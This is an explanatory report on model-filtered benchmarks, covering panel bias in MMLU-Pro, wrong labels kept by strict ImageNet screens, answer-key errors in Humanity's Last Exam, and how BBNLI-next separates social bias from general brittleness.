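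Some benchmark makers already use large, mixed panels. *ProactiveBench* (2026), which tests whether models that handle images and text make proactive suggestions, filtered its items with 22 models from 10 families. Going by Li's measurements, a panel of 22 would still lower each member's score on BigCodeBench by about 1.6 points. *ProactiveBench* argues that the filter will not affect future models, since all of them will face the same data. But those items may be harder for models related to the panel.

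### BigCodeBench-Hard and MMLU-Pro

Penalties of a few points matter most when they change which of two models ranks higher. Li looked for such changes on released benchmarks by comparing how every pair of systems ranked on the kept items and on the full pool. Some near-ties will change order by chance in any subset, so Li also counted the changes in random subsets of the same size.

BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 of the 1,140 tasks. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More*, its makers calculated the solve rate from all the models on their public leaderboard. They also required more than two software libraries per task and set a solution-length threshold of 426 tokens (word fragments). Of 11,628 pairs of systems, 935 changed order on the hard tasks. Random subsets changed the order of 615 to 975 pairs, so this result is within the range of chance. Two subsets of SWE-bench,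 another coding benchmark, were selected without using model answers, and their results were also within the range of chance.

*MMLU-Pro* used a much smaller panel of eight models. Four were from the Llama-2 line, two were versions of Yi, and the other two were a Mistral model and a Gemma model. The filter removed 5,886 questions. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions and new ones from other sources, and GPT-4-Turbo was used to add wrong options.

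Li compared the systems on the original four-option questions, so the new options could not affect the results. MMLU-Pro keeps 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions with the same text. Li had stored MMLU answers for five of the eight filter models. Relative to systems of similar overall accuracy, these five scored 1.68 points lower on the kept questions than they did on all the questions. Llama-2-13B lost the most, 5.36 points, while Yi-6B gained 1.06.

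The changes in order were concentrated among systems that could hardly answer the kept questions:

| Systems compared on MMLU | Pairs | Pairs that changed order | Changes in random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 filter models and 70 systems not derived from them | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| The 35 of these scoring at least 30% on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |

Random guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average. Among the systems not derived from the filter models, the 31 weakest scored between 24.2 and 27.3 per cent on the kept questions, so their order on those questions is weak evidence of their ability. After Li corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 261 changes was large enough to establish a real reversal. Among the 35 stronger systems, the filter and the review together reordered no more pairs than random selection would.

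When Li added 79 systems that other developers had derived from the filter models, 36 reversals were too large to attribute to chance. In all 36, the system that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B.

Some of the reordering could occur because the kept questions are harder. To test this, Li drew more random subsets that matched the kept questions in subject, estimated difficulty and the distribution of correct answer letters. The letters matter because a system that guesses may pick one letter more often than the others. Of 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7B descendant and a system not derived from the filter models, 315 changed order on the kept questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the matched subsets. Stronger systems not derived from the filter models again stayed within the expected range.

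#### What the MMLU-Pro analysis cannot separate

Li can't attribute these changes to the panel alone, because MMLU-Pro's release does not separate the questions the filter removed from those people later removed or reworded. If both counts start from the same 14,042 questions, the later changes account for about 1,600 of the 7,462 missing questions. The matched subsets were also up to two points easier than the kept questions. Li chose the 30 per cent cut-off after seeing the results and describes the matched comparison as exploratory.

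The result was less clear on MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have up to ten options. The filter models again scored about 1.6 points lower than expected, but so did about 14 per cent of comparison groups of models that were not on the panel. The experiments with artificial panels avoid the problem of human review, but they cover only two benchmarks, and Li drew the panels at random, whereas benchmark makers choose theirs.

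### Fixed tests and moving tests

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting model failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They describe how a developer could exploit such a test by pre-training a new model only on text that the adversary was not trained on, so that the two models share fewer errors. Phang and colleagues provide good evidence that this could work, since they found that models ranked lower when they shared their pre-training with the adversary.

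In his July 2022 keynote talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman called it "unfixably broken" to make benchmark test sets by building fixed datasets entirely from examples on which a specific system fails. Besides the loss of coverage that he and Dahl had described, he objected that such a dataset puts any model that resembles that system at a disadvantage. He called the resulting patterns "ranking artifacts" because one can predict them without knowing how able the models are.

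Bowman still considers adversarial collection promising for gathering training data, analysing how models behave and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. For fixed tests, he recommends deciding which skills and subjects to cover, paying careful workers to write a representative sample, and checking every item thoroughly, though he accepts that such tests may be smaller. Bowman and Dahl also see a possible role for adversarial competitions, in which organisers measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems.

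Bowman gave the talk at a workshop run by supporters of the method. In the preface to *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), the organisers argue that writing examples against the latest models helps researchers learn how good those models really are and produces training data aimed at their current weaknesses.

Kiela and colleagues make a fuller case for tests that change over time. Their paper on Dynabench addresses many of the same objections as Bowman and Dahl's, though it is not a reply, since the two appeared in the same month. They argue that a system's worst performance matters more than its average in critical uses. New models need not be judged only on old data, because developers could upload them to the platform, which would test them automatically and use the best as the next adversaries. Scores from different rounds would not be comparable,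 but Kiela and colleagues point out that translation researchers already accept this when their shared test changes each year.

Kiela and colleagues propose using several different models to keep data from depending too much on one adversary. They add that results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models, so the dependence was perhaps not yet a big problem. RoBERTa-Large's below-chance scores on the rounds written against it are evidence against this view. Li's results partly support using several models, since larger panels reduced the own-vote penalty and mixed panels reduced the disadvantage of any one line. Li did not test whether a mixed panel produces a better ranking.

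The MMLU-Pro analysis limits how far Bowman's conclusion extends, but it doesn't refute him. A question could stay in MMLU-Pro even if four of the eight filter models had answered it correctly, so the dataset is not the kind Bowman defined. The filter models were also weak relative to the systems the test was meant to compare. Gemma-7B, one of the filter models, scored 33.7 per cent on the finished test, while GPT-4o scored 72.6. This lenient filter apparently had little effect on the order of systems well above guessing level. But the fall of the Llama-2 descendants is what Bowman's argument predicts for models that resemble the adversary.

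Both sides support adversarial collection as a way to find the weaknesses of current models, but they disagree about the data from earlier rounds. Kiela and colleagues want researchers to keep testing new models on all of it. However, each finished round is a fixed test built from the errors of particular models. The later rounds of Adversarial NLI were collected using RoBERTa's errors, so a new model based on RoBERTa would probably be at a disadvantage on them, and adding more rounds would not change its scores there.

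## Relabelling studies: how many hard items are simply wrong

Phang and colleagues found that annotators agreed less about the items a filter kept, but couldn't tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Researchers can find out by having people relabel the items. Two groups have done this for ImageNet, and their labels show that a strict enough filter keeps more mislabelled items than correctly labelled ones. The share of wrong labels varies much more across released benchmarks, apparently because some builders checked the kept items more carefully than others.

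### Why a failure screen collects wrong labels

If a photograph of a violin is labelled "cello", a model that answers "violin" counts as wrong. A failure screen only compares answers with labels, so it keeps this photograph along with the difficult ones.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 photographs, 50 of them with a wrong label. A model misclassifies 95 of the 950 correctly labelled photographs, and its answer differs from the label on 45 of the 50 mislabelled ones. A screen that keeps every photograph where the model's answer differs from the label keeps 140. Of these, 45, or 32 per cent, have a wrong label, compared with 5 per cent of the pool.

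Guo uses this formula for the share of wrong labels among the kept items:

θ = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the pool, c is the fraction of wrongly labelled items that survive the screen, and f is the fraction of all items that survive. In the example, the share of wrong labels among the surviving items is 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.14 = 0.32. The screen raises the share of wrong labels whenever c is larger than f.

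A more accurate adversary model increases the share of wrong labels among the photographs the screen keeps. If the model misclassifies only 19 of the 950 correctly labelled photographs and still disagrees with 45 wrong labels, the screen keeps 64 photographs, 70 per cent of them wrongly labelled. Real classifiers follow the same trend. Wrong labels account for 18 per cent of the apparent errors of AlexNet, an early image network, and 42 per cent of those of the most accurate of the 66 classifiers that Guo compared.

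### Screening a relabelled ImageNet

To measure c, Guo used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images because people had already identified which of their labels were wrong. For ReImageNet, a relabelling from 2026, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counts an original label as wrong if no boxed object belongs to its class, which is true of 11.1 per cent of the labels. For an older relabelling, ReaL, people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed, and 15.7 per cent of the original labels are wrong by that standard. For 86 per cent of images, the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right.

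Guo used 103 public classifiers as filters. The main results come from 66 "supervised" ones, which had learned from ImageNet's own training labels.

| Rule for keeping an image | Images kept (% of all) | Kept images with a wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 11.1 |
| One ResNet-50 gets it wrong | 23.5 | 28 |
| At least 50 of the 66 classifiers get it wrong | 11.5 | 42 |
| All 66 get it wrong | 3.8 | 61 |

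All 66 classifiers got the same 1,892 images wrong, and ReImageNet gives a definite verdict on 1,833 of these. That is 3.75 per cent of all images with a verdict, so f is 0.0375. The pool contains about 5,410 wrongly labelled images, and roughly 1,120 of them are among the 1,833, so c is about 0.207. The formula then gives 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375 = 0.61, which means that about 61 per cent of the 1,833 images are wrongly labelled. Every classifier got only about 1.6 per cent of the correctly labelled images wrong, so a wrong label makes an image about 13 times as likely to be misclassified by all 66.

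A further 26 per cent of the survivors have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named a different one. Only 11 per cent, or 204 images, are what a builder is looking for, with a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers could name. The share of wrong labels rises to 69 per cent when ReaL is the standard.

Repeated testing filters out items that models failed by chance, but not items with wrong labels. When Guo showed the 66 classifiers eight new random crops of each surviving image, they chose the original label 0.7 per cent of the time. Requiring the same model to fail more times raised the share of wrong labels slightly faster than adding models did.

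People who clean datasets search for wrong labels in much the same way, by flagging images whose labels don't match models' predictions. Guo ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the original label and took the same number of lowest-ranked images as the strict screen had kept. Of these, 58 per cent had a wrong label, and 77 per cent had also been kept by the strict screen. A strict screen is therefore close to a label-error detector, except that the dataset builder keeps the images a cleaner would correct or discard.

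### Predicting the share of wrong labels

Guo found that the share of wrong labels depends mostly on how few images survive, and much less on how the builder made the screen strict. For screens that require more and more models to fail, the fitted curve is approximately

θ ≈ 1.48 × π × f^(−0.42)

Each time the fraction of surviving images halves, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of 1.34, or 1.49 when the builder instead requires one model to fail on more crops.

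The curve also worked for classifiers that Guo had not used to fit it. For 22 models that match images with text, and for 14 models pre-trained on much larger collections, the average error was 2.4 percentage points. Guo also applied the rule behind ImageNet-D, a benchmark of AI-generated images that four models got wrong, to ImageNet's validation images. Of the images it selected, 41.4 per cent had wrong labels, compared with the 41.5 per cent that the curve had predicted.

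All of these tests used the same images, however, and the curve did less well elsewhere:

- **CIFAR-10.** Only 0.8 per cent of this set's test labels are wrong. The strictest screens made from its best classifiers kept between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabelled, and the curve predicted far fewer. The best classifier disagreed with the label on only 0.8 per cent of all the images, so there were hardly any real errors to dilute the wrong labels.
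- **ImageNet-V2.** On this re-creation of the ImageNet test, the curve was right about the images that one ResNet-50 missed (27 per cent wrong labels). It predicted 46 per cent for the images that all 66 classifiers missed, and the true figure was 67.
- **Restricted answers.** ImageNet-A's models could choose only among 200 of the 1,000 classes. Guo replayed a version of its rule on validation images of those classes and found 24.1 per cent wrong labels, where the curve predicted 60.4.

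The last of these errors arose because limiting the choice to 200 classes makes the screen keep fewer images without making it much better at picking out wrong labels. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the rule kept 6.9 per cent of the images instead of 2.3, but the share of wrong labels hardly changed, at 28 per cent. The limit prevents many confusions with the other 800 classes, and these seem to be about as common for correctly labelled images as for mislabelled ones.

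The curve can be off by 20 points or more in either direction, so Guo advises builders with a new pool to relabel a sample of the kept items and recalibrate.

#### Questions about images

A related pattern appears in VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten gave it. In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19 per cent of the official answers were disputed, compared with 66 per cent among the questions that six models all failed. The ImageNet curve predicted such shares with an average error of 1.6 percentage points.

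One of these questions is "Why is the stripe this way on this animal?" The official answer is "photoshop", which one annotator gave. Other annotators suggested heredity, paint and a birth defect, and the models' answers included camouflage and genetics. None of these answers is clearly wrong. Some disputed answers are good, so the 66 per cent is not an error rate.

### Audits of released benchmarks

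These replays don't show how many wrong labels a released benchmark contains, because the builders used other images and usually reviewed them by hand. Guo therefore also audited three released sets, with very different results.

ImageNet-Hard contains 10,980 images that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7 per cent of the rest still had label problems. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and Guo looked up most of these in ReImageNet. For 32 per cent of the 5,464 images checked, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts was correct.

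Guo had no relabelling to consult for the sketches and other images in ImageNet-Hard, so one volunteer labelled 200 of them without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer reached a decision on 143 and judged 41 per cent of those mislabelled. This figure is much less certain. The volunteer had missed 4 of 14 known wrong labels in a check, which suggests that the true share is higher. It could also be lower, because some of the photographs may show a correctly labelled object that is hard to recognise.

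The same volunteer found wrong labels on 10 per cent of 140 images from ImageNet-A, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 16 per cent. That is no higher than the rate for ImageNet as a whole, and the interval also includes ImageNet's rate for the same 200 classes, 6.5 per cent. The audit therefore found no measurable excess, but it can't rule one out, because the volunteer couldn't decide about another 60 images. Depending on those, between 7 and 37 per cent of all 200 images could be wrongly labelled.

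People wrote AdVQA's questions to try to fool a model. Guo found fewer disputed answers in AdVQA (10.5 per cent) than in VQA v2 (19.2 per cent), the dataset it was modelled on, despite expecting more.

#### The effect of human review

ImageNet-A and AdVQA probably did so much better than the curve would suggest because people reviewed the items after filtering. Guo's replay of ImageNet-A's rule left out the builders' final selection by hand, and 24 per cent of the labels it kept were wrong. AdVQA's builders kept a question only if at least two people judged that the image contained the answer.

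The evidence for this explanation is indirect. ImageNet-A's photographs came from different websites and AdVQA's questions from different writers, and either difference could also affect the number of bad labels. Guo proposed the explanation for AdVQA only after seeing the result. ImageNet-Hard also shows that some human review is not enough. Its builders removed doubtful images, whereas ImageNet-A's builders needed a reason to include each image, which may be safer.

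AI judges were a poor substitute for the volunteer. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check the same images, and counted an image as mislabelled when both flagged it. Together they caught about two-thirds of the wrong labels the volunteer had found in ImageNet-Hard's sketches and other sources, but only 1 of 14 in ImageNet-A.

Builders who pay for careful review can apparently bring the rate of wrong labels back to an ordinary level, so these audits answer part of the case against adversarial test sets, though not Bowman and Dahl's objection about lost skills.

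### How corrected labels affect scores and rankings

Wrong labels account for a larger share of the best models' apparent errors than of other models'. When the most accurate of the 103 classifiers was tested on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images, 51 per cent of its errors were on images whose accepted labels were all wrong.

How much the model's score improves after correction depends on the scoring rule. If ReImageNet's classes count as correct in addition to the original label, accuracy rises from 62.5 to 70.5 per cent, but the model still gets credit for repeating a wrong label. Under a stricter rule, which accepts only classes that people found in the image and leaves out images with no ImageNet class, accuracy rises only from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent. The model gains credit for 26 per cent of its former errors but loses credit for 13 per cent of its former successes, where it had given the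 official label for an object that wasn't in the image.

The ranking changed little under the strict rule. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 when they are identical, was 0.93, so about 3.5 per cent of pairs of models changed order. None of the top ten moved by more than two places. CLIP, which had served as the filter, was last of the 103 classifiers and rose only to 101st when Guo added the corrected classes to the accepted answers. Wrong labels therefore explain very little of CLIP's low rank.

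Conclusions about groups of models can be more sensitive to wrong labels. On ImageNet-Hard, the 22 models that match images with text scored 3.7 points below what their ordinary accuracy would predict. With corrected labels, they scored 2.1 points above the prediction, so they seemed robust rather than fragile. But some of those corrections came from the AI judges. On the half that people had relabelled, the models improved but still scored below the prediction.

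Guo also checked how hard the images are once the bad labels are removed. At least 50 of the 66 supervised classifiers got each of 5,735 validation images wrong, and both relabelings confirmed a single, correctly labelled object in only 444 of them. The 36 classifiers not used in this screen averaged 22 per cent accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44 per cent on the confirmed ones, compared with 79 per cent on the whole validation set. So the screen did find some hard images, but it made correct answers on them look about half as common as they were. Rankings are less stable when few items remain, and these 36 classifiers moved by up to eight places between the two sets.

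### Humanity's Last Exam

The questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* are much harder to check than photographs. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the exam in early 2025, with questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Contributors had to submit an answer and a written solution with each question. The organisers then screened the questions by testing them on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1.

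A wrong official answer makes a question more likely to pass this screen, just as a wrong label does for an image. About 19 per cent of the logged attempts passed, so f was about 0.19. If 3 per cent of all attempts had a wrong official answer and nearly all of those passed, then by Guo's formula about 16 per cent of the questions sent to reviewers would have had a wrong answer. Nobody has measured the real share in the pool, but the example shows how much depended on the reviewers catching these errors.

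The paper's journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes two rounds of review. In the first, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field graded each question and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. The 13,000 questions that had passed the screen were narrowed to 6,000 candidates, then to a public set of 2,500 and a private set. But the instructions didn't require reviewers to verify a full solution if this would take more than five minutes, a short time for questions meant to be at the frontier of a field.

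After releasing the exam, its makers offered rewards for reporting errors. They replaced some of the questions they removed with others from a backup pool, according to Scale Labs, which runs the exam's leaderboard.

#### Estimates of the error rate

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, tested one on the exam's biology and chemistry questions and noticed that some official answers seemed wrong. Its audit found that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers in these subjects.

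The makers then ran their own checks and added the results to their paper. Experts disagreed with 15.4 per cent of the official answers overall, and with about 18 per cent in biology, chemistry and health. Each question had several reviewers. With only one, the rate in those three subjects would have been 25 per cent, so part of the gap between the makers' figures and FutureHouse's may come from how many reviewers have to object before a question counts as faulty.

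For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues from Alibaba and its Qwen model group reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, official answer and solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then decided whether to accept the question as released. If a question was faulty but fixable, two groups of experts independently proposed repairs, and internal experts chose one or combined them.

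| Result in *HLE-Verified* | Questions | Share of the exam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as released | 668 | 26.7 |
| Revised and then accepted | 1,143 | 45.7 |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 27.6 |

The team looked for 19 kinds of defect, including unclear notation and gaps in the written solution. Many of these leave the official answer correct, so the findings don't mean that nearly three-quarters of the exam is wrong. "Uncertain" means that the experts couldn't settle the matter with the knowledge and sources they had.

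The effect on scores better shows how much the defects matter. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam than on the original. They gained 30 to 40 points on the questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. Correcting a wrong answer key should help good models, but there is some risk of circularity because Zhai and colleagues used models to help find faulty questions and suggest repairs. This could tilt the revised answer key towards the answers models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

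None of these audits can show how much of the error comes from the screen. Difficult questions are also difficult to write and review, so an unfiltered exam at this level would contain mistakes too. To separate the two causes, someone would have to audit a sample of the questions that the models answered correctly and compare the error rates.

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, now includes this set in its overall index. The makers have also started HLE-Rolling, a version they intend to keep updating.

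#### Scores since the release

When the full exam was released, o1 had the best score, 8 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent. The makers acknowledge that the low scores were "partially by design", because of the screen.

Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-5 reached 25.3 per cent in 2025. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis reported 55.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 questions without images. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 with tools. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' announcement of its latest index. These results come from different versions of the exam and different test conditions, so they are only roughly comparable, but the early scores clearly don't show what models can do today.

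Wrong answers in the key matter more as scores rise. When a model scored 8 per cent, they could hide only a small part of what it knew. If the 15.4 per cent of answers that experts disputed are all wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85 per cent, and Fable 5.2 would be within about 10 points of that. A model that scored much higher would have to repeat some of the exam's mistakes, perhaps because it had seen the official answers.

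## A bias benchmark filtered by models: separating bias from general error

A filtered bias test can mostly measure something other than bias, even when its answer key is correct. The best-documented case is BBNLI-next. Baldini and colleagues made it by using language models to reword an older social-bias benchmark, then keeping the items that models got wrong. In tests such as JUBAKU, people wrote the items. The BBNLI-next researchers also sorted the models' errors by whether they depended on the social group named.

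### The original benchmark

*On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning* (Akyürek, Paik and colleagues, 2022) introduced the older benchmark, BBNLI. It is a natural language inference test, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, and otherwise "contradiction" or "neutral". The premises come from sources such as news websites, tabloids and religious texts, and the hypotheses are generalisations about a social group.

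For example, one premise gives US figures in which men hold 80 per cent of software engineering jobs. A hypothesis might be that women are less talented for these jobs. The figures don't establish this or rule it out, so the correct answer is "neutral". The correct answer is also "neutral" for every other item in the part of BBNLI that tests for bias. That part has about 2,300 sentence pairs on 16 stereotypes about gender, race and religion. Two doctoral students in psychology independently labelled a fifth of the benchmark and agreed almost perfectly.

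Akyürek and colleagues tested only T0, a model trained on many language tasks but not on natural language inference, and it almost never answered "neutral". Baldini and colleagues tested four models tuned for natural language inference, which scored between 91.8 and 97.4 per cent. But the researchers noticed that changing a word or two in a hypothesis could make a model fail, even when the meaning stayed much the same.

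### Building BBNLI-next

The researchers used such rewordings to build a harder benchmark in five steps:

1. **Mask.** They wrote 212 templates in which a blank replaces or joins a word of an original hypothesis, such as "Women are less (blank) for jobs in software engineering".
2. **Refill.** A BERT model suggested the 20 most likely words for each blank, without seeing the premise.
3. **Filter.** ELECTRA, RoBERTa and BART, three of the four tuned models, labelled every resulting pair. The researchers kept a pair if at least one of the three gave an answer other than "neutral".
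4. **Review.** One of the researchers read the 5,239 different hypotheses that remained and rejected 1,463 of them. Of these, 1,307 made sense but expressed no relevant stereotype, such as a claim that white people's electricity use had risen. The other 156 were incoherent.
5. **Add counterfactuals.** If a hypothesis had no counterpart about the other group, the researchers made one by swapping the group's name. They added these counterparts without filtering them.

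The review left 7,888 sentence pairs, and the counterfactuals brought the total to 12,860 in the revised paper. More than a third of the final dataset therefore consists of counterfactuals, which were not required to fool a model.

Average accuracy fell from about 95 per cent on BBNLI to 57.5 per cent on BBNLI-next. The fourth model, ALBERT, was not used in the filtering, but its accuracy still fell from 95.7 to 68.9 per cent. The new items are therefore hard for more than just the models used to select them, although all four models learned the task from the same four datasets and may share some errors.

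#### How much of the fall comes from selection

The published counts let readers separate the effect of the new wording from that of the filter. The templates and premises gave 4,156 masked pairs. With 20 words for each blank, the filter had up to 83,120 pairs to select from. ELECTRA got 9,322 of them wrong, BART 4,751 and RoBERTa 3,720.

| Adversary model | Errors on BBNLI (%) | Errors on all refilled pairs (%) | Errors on BBNLI-next (%) |
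|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 8.2 | 11.2 | 66.2 |
| BART | 3.6 | 5.7 | 37.6 |
| RoBERTa | 2.6 | 4.5 | 31.6 |

New wording raised the error rates by two or three percentage points, and the later steps raised them by another 27 to 55 points. The middle column would have been somewhat higher if the researchers had dropped duplicates before counting, and the review and the counterfactuals also affected the last column. But most of the increase comes from keeping the examples that models got wrong.

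ELECTRA also failed on at least half of the pairs the filter kept. It failed on 9,322 pairs, and the three models together failed on at most 17,793, which would be the total if no two models had failed on the same pair. BBNLI-next is therefore weighted towards whatever confuses ELECTRA.

Filtering and review also changed which stereotypes the benchmark covers. The candidate pool had up to 5,760 pairs on the stereotype that Black people are criminals, but the finished dataset has eight. Only two pairs remain on the stereotype that Asian men are feminine, and none on the stereotype that Catholic women have many children. Two stereotypes, which link Black people with drug use and with ghettos, make up 96 per cent of the items on race, so a model's average score for race mostly reflects those two.

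#### What the reviewer checked

The review took about 16 hours, or 11 seconds per hypothesis. The reviewer judged whether each hypothesis expressed a stereotype, or the reverse of one, but did not recheck every combination of premise and hypothesis, so some may be less clearly neutral than the answer key implies.

One of BBNLI's premises is that opioid and stimulant use is rising in the United States. An approved hypothesis is that substance use has increased dramatically among Black Americans. A national rise doesn't prove a rise in any particular group, so "neutral" is defensible. But a model that answers "entailment" may be applying the national trend to every group, in which case it would give the same answer about white Americans.

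### Why accuracy and the original score fall short

Because "neutral" is always correct, one could count every other answer as a sign of bias. Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023) tested this idea in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, using models whose bias they had set.

The researchers used pairs such as "The nurse is playing tennis" and "The woman is playing tennis". The correct answer is again "neutral", but a model that assumes nurses are women would answer "entailment". They trained BERT models on data with the same number of wrong labels each time, but varied the share of those labels that followed a stereotype from 0 to 100 per cent. A good measure of bias should rise with that share. For the English models, the proportion of answers other than "neutral" had a correlation of −0.263 with that share, so counting errors did not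 show how biased the models were.

A score that accounted for which wrong label a model chose had a correlation of 0.999. It averages three proportions: entailments on stereotypical pairs, contradictions on anti-stereotypical pairs, and answers other than "neutral" on pairs about occupations without a gender stereotype. The researchers acknowledge that the near-perfect result may be partly due to their artificial setup, which used few occupations and sentence patterns. The score can also be raised by errors that have nothing to do with gender. A model that answered "entailment" to everything would treat men and women identically but score (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67 out of 1.

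#### The aggregate score

BBNLI has its own bias score, which also uses the direction of the errors. It has the same form as the BBQ score described earlier, 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1), but r is now the share of errors that follow the stereotype. Such errors are entailments on stereotypical hypotheses and contradictions on anti-stereotypical ones. Every answer other than "neutral" is an error, so with N items the formula reduces to

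100 × (errors that follow the stereotype − errors that go against it) / N

A score of zero means that errors in favour of stereotypes and errors against them are equally common, however many there are. On 1,000 items, a model that makes no errors scores zero, and so does a model that makes 200 errors of each kind.

T0's score of 6.79 on BBNLI shows how many errors the formula can hide. If T0 had never answered "neutral", that score would mean about 53 stereotypical errors for every 47 anti-stereotypical ones. When Akyürek and colleagues rewrote the same material as questions, T0's score rose to 19.41, which would mean about 60 stereotypical errors for every 40 anti-stereotypical ones. In both cases, far more errors would cancel out than would be left to produce the score.

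A later survey, *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024), still presents the aggregate score as a measure of bias. It reports that T0 scores 4.49 for gender, 12.77 for race and 13.98 for religion, and concludes that the model has "a notable degree of bias".

Ignoring the direction of errors stops opposite errors from cancelling out, but it can make random variation look like a preference. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) runs each question ten times and scores how far the answers depart from an even split, in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that chose between the two answers by tossing a fair coin would average 0.246, even though it had no preference.

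### Sorting errors by pairs

Baldini and colleagues partly solve the problem by comparing the model's answers to both hypotheses in a counterfactual pair. They count each error as pro-stereotype or anti-stereotype bias, depending on its direction, if the answers differ. If the model gives the same wrong answer to both, they attribute both errors to brittleness, because the errors don't depend on the group.

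Take the premise about software engineering jobs, the stereotypical hypothesis "Women are less competitive for jobs in software engineering" and its counterpart about men. A model can answer this pair in nine ways:

| Answer about women | Answer about men | Pro-stereotype | Anti-stereotype | Ignores the group | Effect on aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
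| entailment | neutral | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| neutral | contradiction | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| entailment | contradiction | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| neutral | entailment | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| contradiction | neutral | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| contradiction | entailment | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| entailment | entailment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| contradiction | contradiction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, the model accepts the claim that women are less competitive but neither accepts nor rejects the same claim about men, so it makes one pro-stereotype error. In the fifth row, it does the reverse and makes one anti-stereotype error. In the eighth row, it accepts both claims and makes two errors, but its answer is the same for both groups.

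The researchers add up each column over all pairs and divide each total by the number of items. The three results sum to the model's error rate, so every error falls into a category. The aggregate score is the pro-stereotype figure minus the anti-stereotype figure.

Pairing matters most when a model makes the same error for both groups. In the aggregate score, the two errors in the eighth row cancel. If someone reported stereotypical and anti-stereotypical errors separately without pairing the answers, they would count these two errors as one instance of each kind of bias. Baldini and colleagues observed such a case with a premise about the wealth gap between Black and white Americans. ELECTRA answered "contradiction" both to the claim that white people live in clean and stable households and to the same claim about Black people.

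### What the four models' errors consist of

The paired measures give the following breakdown, as percentages of all items:

| Model | Error rate | Pro-stereotype | Anti-stereotype | Ignores the group | Share of errors that ignore the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 66.24 | 12.00 | 4.92 | 49.32 | 74 |
| BART | 37.63 | 7.85 | 7.40 | 22.38 | 59 |
| RoBERTa | 31.56 | 9.77 | 8.89 | 12.91 | 41 |
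| ALBERT (not a filter model) | 29.78 | 7.45 | 7.28 | 15.04 | 51 |

These error rates imply an average accuracy of 58.7 per cent rather than 57.5, and 70.2 for ALBERT rather than 68.9. They match the average in the first version of the work, which Baldini and colleagues presented in 2023 and later revised. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

ELECTRA shows most clearly why the error rate doesn't measure bias. It makes more than twice as many errors as RoBERTa, so a ranking by accuracy would make it look by far the most biased model. But it makes errors that depend on the group on 16.9 per cent of items, compared with 18.7 per cent for RoBERTa. On religion, ELECTRA gets 76.34 per cent of the items wrong, but none of these errors depends on the group. For example, it gives the same wrong answer whether the hypothesis names Muslims or Christians.

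The aggregate scores would mislead in a different way. They are 7.08 for ELECTRA, 0.88 for RoBERTa, 0.45 for BART and 0.17 for ALBERT. The last three models look almost unbiased, but the group named affects their errors on about 15 to 19 per cent of items. Baldini and colleagues argue that a model with large but equal bias in both directions is still undesirable, and that someone unfamiliar with the score might think it was ready for use.

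#### What the filter found

The filter revealed group-dependent errors that BBNLI had not. On BBNLI, the four models got only 4.7 per cent of items wrong on average, which left few errors to analyse. In some of the new items, a small rewording made a model accept a claim about women that it didn't accept about men.

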